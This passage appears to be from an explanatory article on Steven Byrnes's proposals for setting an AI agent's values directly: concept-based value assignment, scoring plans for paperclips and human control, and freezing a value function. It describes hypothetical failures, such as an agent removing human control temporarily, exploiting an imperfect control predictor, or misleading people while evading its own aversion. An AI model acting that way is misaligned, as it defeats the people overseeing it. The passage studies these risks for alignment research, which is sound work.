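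This removes the risk that training attaches value to the wrong concept, but only if the designers can identify the right one. The agent's aim may still not extend to new situations, which has made Byrnes more pessimistic about the plan. Some researchers hope to find concepts precise enough to avoid this problem. Byrnes knows of none that is precise in every future the agent could bring about, safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting society from other dangerous AIs.

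A designer could also use a version of the two-layer design described earlier, in which a simple rule combines the outputs of separate predictors. Byrnes's example is an agent that rates each plan on how many paperclips it will produce and on whether people will remain in control. The second rating covers the whole course of the plan, because an agent that cared only about the final outcome could take control away from people and give it back later.

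The rule for combining scores can change which plan the planner chooses. Suppose one plan scores 10 for paperclips and 2 for human control, and another scores 5 and 6. Averaging the scores puts the first plan ahead, by 6 to 5.5, but using each plan's lower score puts the second ahead, by 5 to 2. Under either rule, the predictors can be wrong, and the planner will tend to find plans that the control predictor scores too highly.

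A reader raised another problem with desires that apply only to the present situation. Someone who dislikes the smell of a passage on the way to work may put on a mask, and disliking the smell gives them no reason not to. Similarly, an agent with a long-term goal and an aversion to misleading people might look for plans that mislead them without triggering the aversion. The reader concluded that even a real aversion wouldn't be a robust safeguard.

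The simplest direct way to set the agent's aims is to freeze the entire value function once the agent seems to want the right things. Byrnes thinks this is too crude. The agent might lose some ability, because learned values also store useful habits, although a planner with a good world model could make up for some of the loss. Freezing also preserves errors. The copy of KataGo that kept losing to the same attacker had stopped learning, so its defeats could not change how it valued its rings of stones.

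The Anthropic experiment described earlier, in which researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader, gives some reason to think that direct intervention can work. But weakening an unwanted concept is easier than installing a lasting aim, and such a language model may have no separate value function to edit. To test Byrnes's plan, researchers would need to take an agent with a separate critic, set the value of a concept by hand, and put the agent in situations where the concept no longer occurs with the things that usually accompany it, as when the coin in CoinRun was no longer at the end of the level.
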